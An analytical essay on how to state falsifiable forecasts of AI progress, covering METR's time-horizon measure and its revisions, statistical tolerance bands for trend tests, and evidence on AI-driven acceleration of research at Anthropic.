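Lakatos offers some support for this, since he wrote that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". On that view, a bad year for AI would be only an anomaly until someone had a theory that explained both the earlier growth and the slowdown. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he thought people must always keep a failing programme until a rival appears. He seems to have thought it reasonable to abandon Marxism without one. A dated forecast is also much simpler than Newton's mechanics. If the measure misses the required rate, the forecast was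 wrong, whether or not anyone can explain why.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Matt Runchey asks why more people don't demand that forecasters specify in advance when their models would count as wrong. His main example is METR, which has committed to an exponential curve and a doubling time but not to any observation that would make it abandon the curve instead of adjusting the doubling time.

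As an alternative, Runchey suggests a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. Applied to AI, it would look roughly like this:

H(t) = A + (t_c − t)^m · [B + D·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

H is the logarithm of the time horizon and t_c is a critical date. If m lies between 0 and 1, growth speeds up as that date approaches. The cosine term adds spurts and pauses that come closer and closer together. If m is 1 and D is 0, the formula reduces to METR's exponential. Runchey points out that the model would fail if the critical date passed without a change of regime, if m fell outside its range, or if the spurts and pauses were missing from the data.

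This is more than most forecasters offer, but it needs more precise wording. Runchey describes the critical date as the point where the time horizon, H, stops being a finite, meaningful number. In the formula, however, if m is between 0 and 1, H reaches the finite value A on that date, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. So it is unclear what anyone would have to observe to test the prediction.

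Runchey also publicly commits to dropping the hypothesis for METR's measure if a competent analyst fits the model to METR's data within twelve months and finds m out of range or no significant oscillation. Yet he thinks the series is too short to estimate seven parameters reliably. An analyst might well find no significant oscillation in so little data even if the hypothesis were true.

The two demands are compatible. Anyone who makes a forecast, including a doubter who expects a plateau by 2028, should say what would refute it. A doubter who only thinks that the evidence for stacking is weak has made no forecast and doesn't need to provide a model. But Alexander is right that such a person has no grounds for assuming that AI will stay below a dangerous level.

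A similar dispute concerns how far people should rely on untested models. The blogger titotal, who criticised the model behind the AI 2027 forecast, wants models to have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching existing data before anyone bases decisions on them. The forecasters' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school. The need to make such decisions is a good reason to make the best forecast one can, but it doesn't make an untested model more reliable.

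One number and one date can be enough to state a failure condition, without an elaborate model. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which he said might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon had not reached that level, although its doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. For an advance prediction, the number and date would have to be on record before the year's models came out.

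## Choosing the measure of progress in advance

Anyone could check the eight-hour mark that Greenblatt recalled for August 2025, because METR had already defined the time horizon and kept publishing it. A test that runs for several years is riskier because the tasks may become too easy, or the organisation in charge may replace many of them. Either could change the verdict without any change in AI.

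### Five requirements

A measure for an advance statement should meet five requirements:

- It has no ceiling that AI could reach within the test period. Otherwise the measure will flatten even if progress doesn't.
- Its definition stays fixed, including the tasks, the scoring and the statistical method.
- Its keeper is independent of the people who make the claim and of the companies that sell the models.
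- It has a known link to something people care about, such as how much work AI can do.
- Equal steps on its scale mean equal advances, at least roughly.

The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet. Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, and stretching the scale can turn the same progress into a straight line or a plateau. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, but he thinks no such scale exists for AI. If he is right, an advance statement can test whether a named measure grows exponentially, but not whether AI ability itself does. That test is still useful because many people base their forecasts on the measure.

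Four candidates compare as follows:

| Requirement | Time horizon | ECI | Computing price-performance | Success on real work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ceiling in the test period | None in principle, but the long tasks run out | Single benchmarks run out, but new ones can replace them | None close | 100% for any given kind of task |
| Fixed definition | Two major revisions in 2026 | New benchmarks and results can move old scores | Good, once the type of calculation is fixed | Poor, because staff change what they delegate |
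| Independent keeper | METR | Epoch AI | Anyone can work it out from prices and specifications | Usually the AI companies |
| Link to what people care about | Moderate: well-specified software tasks | Moderate: a broad mix of tests | Weak: an input to AI, not an ability | Strong |
| Equal steps mean equal advances | Doubtful, especially below 30 minutes | Only within Epoch AI's statistical model | Yes | No |

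Kurzweil's chart plots computing price-performance, the number of calculations a dollar buys. This measure does well on most of the formal requirements, but chips could keep getting cheaper for years after every AI method had stalled, so the claim about AI paradigms could pass the test and still be false.

The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so doubling a score has no meaning, and a defender would have to commit to a yearly gain in points instead. The ECI is a reasonable second measure, but the time horizon is the better main one, because its unit is human working time and a doubling is easy to understand. METR has also published enough about the time horizon for outsiders to find its faults.

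### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. For most of them, METR asks people to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

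Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's general ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.14 and β is 0.6 (invented values), the horizon is about two hours. The same model would succeed on 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

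This logistic curve relates success to task length and is unrelated to the S-curves that describe progress over time. The regression does not use release dates. The exponential trend appears only when METR plots the resulting horizons against those dates, so the method does not build in the trend.

An advance statement should use the 50% horizon, not the 80% horizon. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, and METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. The fitted curve becomes shallower to allow for the new successes, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task. A defender of the claim could then miss an 80% target because the models had improved.

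The statement should also fix the type of curve. In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public made little difference to most models' 50% horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR thought the model's high scores on those tasks were legitimate.

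Even an organization that measures progress carefully makes mistakes and leaves gaps. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its measurements. It also skips some releases, and its September list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The statement should therefore require that any correction apply to every model's score, and that a missing measurement never count as evidence that progress is flattening.

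### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a new version of the 170-task set behind the seven-month doubling time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and moved the tests to different software. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

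The new version changed some of the doubling times:

| Models included | Original version | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 on agree partly because METR reused the original scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-scoring them. METR joined these to the new scores and calls the result a "stitched" trend. The figures for models from 2023 on differ enough that a defender who had promised a doubling every 150 days would have failed on the original version and passed on the new one.

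METR thinks the new suite is better but probably covers a slightly different range of difficulty, since there were no strict rules for selecting tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The old scores therefore can't be converted to the new ones by multiplying them all by the same number.

A line on logarithmic scales does better. METR's comparison gives both estimates for seven models, and the best-fitting line through them is roughly

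log₂(new) = 1.26·log₂(old) − 1.53

with both horizons in minutes. Horizons shorter than about an hour went down, and longer ones went up. One doubling on the original version became about 1.26 doublings on the new one, so someone who had promised two doublings a year would need about 2.5 a year on version 1.1 to show the same progress. Seven models are too few for a precise conversion, but ignoring the change would be much worse.

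### When the long tasks run out

Models soon came close to saturating version 1.1, meaning that they already solved most of its tasks, according to Cotra (2026), who works at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

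In May METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so a stall of several months could easily go unnoticed.

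The useful life of a set of tasks is easy to estimate. If the horizon is now H, the doubling time is T, and the tasks give reliable results up to a length of M, they will last for

T × log₂(M / H)

If the horizon starts at five hours (H) and doubles every four months (T), it will pass the 16-hour limit of the tasks (M) in less than seven months. In a three-year test that began at 16 hours, the same pace would take the horizon to about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. Even at the old seven-month pace, it would reach about 565 hours, or roughly 14 working weeks. Nobody can time enough people on tasks that long, so a defender must either keep the test short or accept that many of the task lengths will be estimates.

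METR's next revision came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is between the 131 days and the 89 days of version 1.1. Calling this a speed-up or a slowdown would require comparing the same models over the same period on both sets of tasks.

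### A rule for changing versions

A rule for version changes has to protect both sides. A sceptic could mistake a worn-out set of tasks for a plateau in AI, while a defender could welcome a new version because it happened to give a faster trend. An advance statement could include these terms:

- The version in force on the first day decides the verdict for as long as it still gives usable measurements.
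- Before a new version replaces it, the keeper scores at least eight of the same models on both, including old and recent ones.
- The keeper publishes the conversion, with its uncertainty, and the judge applies it to the required rate as well as to the scores.
- If the old version becomes unusable and no conversion appears within six months, the test is void.

The definition of "unusable" also needs numerical limits. One option is to stop using the measure when the leading model's 95% interval spans more than a factor of eight, or when fewer than ten tasks are as long as its horizon. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Opus 4.6 would have failed on the width of its interval, and Mythos Preview on the number of tasks. The exact limits are debatable, but they have to be set before anyone knows whom they will help.

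A void test is neither a success nor a failure, so a defender could avoid failure by repeatedly choosing measures that were about to run out. Naming a backup measure, such as the ECI, and its required rate at the start would help prevent this. Changing to the backup would then be part of the original prediction, unlike a switch to a more flattering measure, which Lakatos would have called ad hoc. Void tests should also stay on the public record so that readers can see whether a claim has ever completed a test.

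### Equal multiples can be unequal advances

On a logarithmic plot of task length, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first step is much easier for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's regression assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time humans need for a task doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using a spline, a flexible curve, which they constrained never to slope downwards.

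Their spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one, and a small gain in ability can take a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. The new estimates also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be just a product of the spline's extra flexibility.

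This matters most for historical rates. On version 1.1, the frontier horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. Almost half of them, about 3.1, lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, where doublings were easier to achieve. Forecasts based on this period may therefore overestimate how fast the horizon will grow.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and a test that starts at several hours avoids the flat region they found. But there may be other flat regions at longer task lengths, where METR has few tasks and has timed people on even fewer. It would be sensible for METR to publish a new plot of difficulty against human time whenever it adds longer tasks.

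### Rates hold up better than levels

Some errors in the time horizon have little effect on a test of its growth rate. METR treats its estimates of the times humans take to complete tasks as exact, even though it ignores failed attempts and often has only a few successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

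Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a different coding benchmark, estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times Cotra's figure. But it reports a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to the 4.3 months that METR found on version 1.1 for models from 2023 on.

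An advance statement should therefore specify a rate of growth rather than a level, such as 100 hours by a certain date. Errors that affect all tasks equally would not change the rate, but errors that grow with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced one such error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

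### The dispute over real work

In November 2026, one day after METR's update, Naam argued that the time horizon badly misrepresents what AI can do in real jobs. His main evidence, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success, came from work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the leading models of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

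Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for the comparison, because he estimated the horizons on METR's scale from ECI scores. Only a very large error in that conversion would explain a 33-fold gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could affect the September comparison, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because he used matching models on both sides for those.

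The objection that some real tasks are impossible is stronger. Suppose 15% of the jobs that staff give an AI cannot be done, perhaps because the data they need do not exist. To reach an 80% success rate overall, the AI must then succeed on 94% of the others. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, this alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter.

METR's own 80% figures may also be too high. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they overstate current ability roughly tenfold. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at a high success rate the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. A correction of that size would shrink Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

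The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real work. Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours was already four to eight times as long in May, so a gap remains, but it is much smaller than 33-fold.

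Corrections to the level cannot explain the slower growth that Naam found. However, OpenAI's figures for success near 50% suggest faster growth. In March its agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If β were again 0.6, the rise to 46% would equal about 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months, close to METR's pace. This calculation is rough because β may be different for real work, but it suggests that agents could be getting better at longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

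Success on real work is a poor main measure of progress because the mix of tasks keeps changing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring training runs with its 25% rate on complex code for running finished models. If staff gave agents equal numbers of each task, the average would be 52%. If they shifted to 70% monitoring and 30% coding, the average would rise to 63% with no improvement in the models.

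A shift towards harder tasks can also hide real progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Human help complicates the count too. Fortune (2026) reported that, in data OpenAI published that month, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These were hours of agent time, so they are not comparable with METR's hours of human time.

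A company could fix most of this by setting aside a sample of real tasks, keeping it secret from the people who train the models, and giving it to each new model under the same rules. An outside organisation would have to check the scores.

METR's own results suggest that the time horizon reveals little about judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The speed-up Epoch AI found has a similar limit.

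Models are also improving at designing tests. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But these grades only rank the models and can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For now, a defender who commits to a rate of improvement should do so only for well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can check.

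## Setting the required rate of improvement

A defender of the stacked S-curve claim has to choose a measure and then say how fast that measure must rise. The required rate determines how much each new paradigm has to achieve.

### What each paradigm must supply

Suppose successors take over every T months and the claim requires the measure to double every D months. Between taking the lead and losing it, each paradigm must multiply the measure by

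2^(T/D)

If a new paradigm arrives every two years, each must raise METR's time horizon about 11-fold to sustain the old doubling time of seven months, or about 100-fold to sustain the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

| Time between successors | Multiplication needed, doubling every 7 months | Multiplication needed, doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
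| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 11 | 100 |
| 4 years | 116 | 10,300 |
| 9 years | 44,000 | 1.1 billion |

If the time between successor paradigms doubles, the gain each must deliver is squared, so the required gain depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. A defender who counts every refinement in training needs successors often, but they can be small. One who counts only advances as big as the transformer, for which Alexander estimated a wait of about nine years, needs each to deliver a 44,000-fold gain. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, that would mean tasks that take one person about 350 years of full-time work.

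The formula uses only the level of the measure when a paradigm took the lead and the level when its successor did, so checking this doesn't require guessing the paradigm's ceiling.

On the ECI, a paradigm must add a set number of points instead of improving by a multiple. At 14 points a year, a paradigm that leads for two years must add 28 points. Epoch AI scores o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154.0. That gain of 17 points in 14 months is almost exactly the required pace, but it doesn't test the claim because Epoch AI calculated the 14-point rate from reasoning models.

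### Which past rate to require

METR's published doubling times range from 196 days to 89, depending mostly on the first year included. If the horizon starts at five hours, they imply very different targets for a year later:

| Past rate | Doublings a year | Target after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (from 2019) | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 131 days (from 2023) | 2.8 | 35 hours |
| 110 days (November 2026 update) | 3.3 | 50 hours |
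| 89 days (from 2024) | 4.1 | 86 hours |

A measured horizon of 30 hours would meet the first target and miss the other three.

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median forecast at 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The next model, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. If that measurement is accurate, one release achieved two-thirds of the doublings that the long-run rate required for the whole year. A prediction of only the long-run rate could therefore have proved correct in December even if progress had slowed sharply after that release.

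The long-run rate has the advantage of covering several changes of method, which are the subject of the claim. But if the horizon is now doubling every 110 days, progress could slow by over 40% and still meet the long-run rate. The recent rate is closer to what Alexander expects, since he thinks the next paradigm will improve as fast as LLMs do now. But this rate comes from two or three years dominated by one paradigm, and may include a burst that no successor will repeat.

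Even the start of the recent period is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024. The April date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

A defender could also set a minimum rate that doesn't depend on any past trend, such as one doubling a year, because slower progress would no longer justify a particular investment. That is reasonable if the claim is "at least one doubling a year" and not "the trend will continue". Someone who says in 2026 that the trend will continue probably means the recent trend, and should commit to that rate. The long-run rate can be a second, weaker claim, judged separately.

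### How far a result may stray

Progress is uneven, so a result slightly below the required rate shouldn't refute the claim. The allowance has to come from somewhere other than the defender's generosity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to calculate it. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

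Each year y changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n with standard deviation σ. The shocks shift y permanently, as in a series with a unit root.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest value. The variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows faster because an error in the slope matters more the further the line extends.

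The same model can describe the time horizon if y is the horizon's base-2 logarithm, so that one unit is one doubling. If the required rate is 3.33 doublings a year (one every 3.6 months), m = 6 and σ is an illustrative 0.7 doublings, the standard deviation of the error after one year is 0.7 × √(1 + 1/6), or 0.76. A one-sided 95% band extends 1.645 standard deviations below the forecast, so the claim fails if the horizon has doubled fewer than about 2.1 times. After two years, the forecast is 6.67 doublings and the claim fails below about 4.8.

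Those floors assume that σ is known exactly. If the defender has to estimate it from the same six yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula uses Student's t distribution instead of the normal. Its fatter tails raise the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.015, and the floors drop to about 1.8 and 4.4 doublings.

The value of σ matters more than this correction. Farmer and Lafond estimated it for dozens of technologies. Converted from natural logarithms to doublings, some of their values give these floors for the same required rate:

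| σ, in doublings | Source | Floor after one year | Floor after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | Transistors | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | DRAM (computer memory) | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | Illustrative value above | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | DNA sequencing | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Faster-improving technologies also tended to be noisier. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the data, halved in cost about 1.2 times a year, while the time horizon is doubling almost three times as fast. Extending the two curves that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship would give the horizon a σ of 1.3 or 2.6 doublings. At 2.6, the horizon could shrink over a year without failing the test. Extrapolating so far beyond the data is risky, but it suggests that a σ of 0.7 may be too low.

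A rough estimate from AI data supports this. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models includes four scores between September 2024 and April 2025: 136.6, 142.7, 144.6 and 147.1. Treating them as a random walk gives a σ of about 7 points a year, half the yearly trend. But two of the models came out only 16 days apart, and leaving out the earlier one cuts the estimate to less than 4 points. If noise in the time horizon were the same fraction of its trend, σ would be between 0.9 and 1.7 doublings. Part of this noise is measurement error rather than uneven progress, since the 90% interval for o1-mini's score is five points wide.

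A large σ reduces the chance of rejecting the claim when it is true, but it also makes a real slowdown harder to detect. Suppose the horizon's true pace fell back to one doubling every seven months. With a σ of 0.7, the test would detect this about 55% of the time after one year and 83% after two. With a σ of 1.2, those chances would fall to about 20% and 34%. An advance statement should therefore give both σ and the chance of detecting a stated slowdown, so that readers can see how much risk the defender is taking.

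The floor also depends on the number of past years used to estimate the rate. The example treats 3.33 doublings a year as an average over six yearly changes, but the average in METR's data since 2019 is much slower. If only the last two years support the faster rate, m is 2, the multiplier for an estimated σ rises to 6.3, and the floor after one year falls below zero. A test that requires a recent rate therefore needs a σ from another source and a justification for that choice.

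Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the model predicts once they allowed for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. In the example, moderate autocorrelation (θ = 0.5 in their notation) leaves the one-year floor almost unchanged and lowers the two-year floor from 4.4 to 4.0.

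The selection of technologies in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" probably makes trends look a little too dependable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the period couldn't have known which to drop.

### Why the claim needs an upper limit

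A claim of constant growth needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because unexpectedly fast progress also counts against it. In the example with a σ of 0.7, the matching upper limits are about 4.9 doublings after one year and 9.0 after two.

The simple stacking model doesn't explain a faster rate. The gains from one paradigm to the next may have grown, successors may be arriving sooner, or something other than new methods may be driving progress. Anyone who would accept any of these explanations should claim a minimum rate rather than a constant one.

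A defender who had committed in early 2024 to the ECI's previous rate would have seen progress run almost twice as fast over the next two years. That would have broken the limit if the noise σ were as low as in the example.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company's growth rate changes. Similarly, a measure that tracks the best model from any company can change slope when a different company takes the lead, so an advance statement should specify whether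 it covers one company or all of them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

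The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

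Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests the difference may arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the example above, a 1.9-fold speed-up would break the upper limit within a year, while a 1.4-fold speed-up would stay just inside it for a year and break it after two.

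Much of the debate is about whether this is a new kind of acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. If each company has sped up once, Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. On that reading, the METR result is further evidence of one paradigm's effect and little evidence that AI is speeding up research.

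In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change of slope more plausible. This doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which also involves a lasting change.

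METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it probably accounted for less in late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Anthropic set a test of this kind in advance in its safety policy, as Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Using the fastest earlier rate is a good precaution because a slow baseline would exaggerate any acceleration. METR warns that its own estimate may have this problem.

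The threshold's tolerance is less carefully defined. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The word "expecting" loosens the threshold further. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

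### Progress per unit of input

A measure can keep improving at the required rate because researchers find better methods, because companies spend more, or because AI does more of the research. The sustained-rate version of the claim passes in all three cases, but only the first supports the idea that new paradigms are keeping progress exponential. The three causes also differ in how likely they are to continue.

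The limits on spending are the easiest to see. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI (2026) explains that sustaining recent growth in computing power takes exponentially increasing capital, and that the largest laboratories now plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until they hold most of it. To keep up their pace after that, the world would have to add computing power faster, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

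To separate methods from spending, a defender can state the rate per doubling of computing power:

k = log₂(H₂/H₁) / log₂(C₂/C₁)

H₁ and H₂ are the time horizons of the leading models at the start and end of the test, and C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train them. Some invented figures show how the verdicts can differ:

| Case | Horizon doublings a year | Yearly growth in training compute | Horizon doublings per compute doubling (k) |
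| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting trend | 3.33 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Spending surge | 3.33 | 6-fold | 1.3 |
| Chip shortage | 1.5 | 1.7-fold | 2.0 |

In the spending surge, the horizon grows at the required rate, but each doubling of compute produces less progress than before. In the chip shortage, the horizon grows by less than the one-year floor of 1.8 doublings, even though methods are improving slightly faster relative to compute.

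Companies often don't publish how much compute they use, so an outside estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Over one year of the starting trend, an error of that size in compute growth could put k anywhere from 1.2 to 4.1. Over three years, the range narrows to about 1.6 to 2.3. The input-adjusted test therefore needs a longer period than the raw test.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. To work out what this implies for software, Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find, so their growth rates add. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth and has not sped up, doubling the total growth rate requires efficiency to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra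 uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight.

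Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers had become faster would buy more compute for their experiments too. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only three times as much labour and compute if both rise together. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since experiment compute is a separate input. But a statement that adjusts only for training compute could count gains from a larger experiment budget as gains from new methods.

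No adjustment will separate the inputs cleanly. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer's successor might be another such innovation, helping little at today's training budgets but a great deal at ten times the budget. The gain would then depend on the method and the spending together, and could not be meaningfully divided between them.

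Adjusting for inputs does not necessarily produce better forecasts either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. When one method's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

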